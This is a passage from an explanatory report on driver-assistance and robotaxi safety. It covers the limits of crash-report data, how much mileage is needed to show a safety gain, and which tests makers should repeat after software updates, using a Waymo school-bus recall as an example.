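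Makers can fairly reply that crash reports are biased against them. The reports include crashes that happened with the automation on but none that it prevented, and a company whose cars report crashes automatically looks worse than one that relies on people to report them. NHTSA is also cautious about what its crash reports can prove. Espeland (2026), presenting the agency's analysis of 1,493 crashes involving driverless systems, called the results descriptive statistics and made no safety claims. Makers hold the data that could settle the argument, since they can know where each car was, what software it had and when the automation was on. A maker that wants credit for preventing crashes should let independent researchers analyse these records.

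### What to retest after an update

Crash statistics build up slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a feature has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a maker needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If 100,000 cars each drove 500 miles a month with the feature on, that would take six months. A maker that changed the feature every month would not collect that much evidence about any one version.

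Even an update that improves the car can invalidate earlier evidence. In the worked example, letting the car brake by itself for half of the hazards would cut crashes from about 7.1 to 3.6 per million hours if attentive drivers still failed to respond to only 5 per cent of the remaining hazards. If they came to trust the car more and their failure rate rose to 15 per cent, there would be about 8 crashes per million hours, more than before the update. The benefit would disappear at a failure rate of about 13 per cent.

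Installing a fix is not evidence that it works, either. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they could pass stopped school buses. Its software update was supposed to have corrected this fault in every affected vehicle by 17 November that year. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since that date. More driving or closer scrutiny might explain some of the increase, but they would not explain why updated vehicles were still passing school buses.

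A sensible rule is to repeat any test that might have come out differently with the new software. The maker should keep relying on an old result only if it can show that the new software would not have changed it.

| What the update changes | What the maker should repeat |
|---|---|
| How the camera judges attention | Tests of detection and false alarms, for different drivers, eyewear and lighting |
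| When warnings come, or what clears them | Timing tests, then several weeks of recordings from ordinary drivers |
| What the automation can handle | Surprise trials after a long, faultless drive, using hazards the car still cannot handle |
| Where or how drivers can switch it on | Tests of whether drivers know what the car is doing |
| None of these, such as the music player | A check that monitoring and warnings behave as before |

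The maker can also learn what an update does by sending it first to a randomly chosen tenth of its cars. The drivers and roads will be similar in both groups, so a difference in long glances or late braking is probably due to the update. The maker should decide beforehand what difference would make it stop the release. An urgent safety fix should go to everyone at once, so the maker then has to rely on tests and a weaker comparison of driving before and after the update.

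The maker also needs to compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not only with the one before it. Ten updates that each delay a warning by 0.2 seconds might all seem harmless, but together they delay it by 2 seconds, in which time a car at 130 km/h travels about 72 metres.
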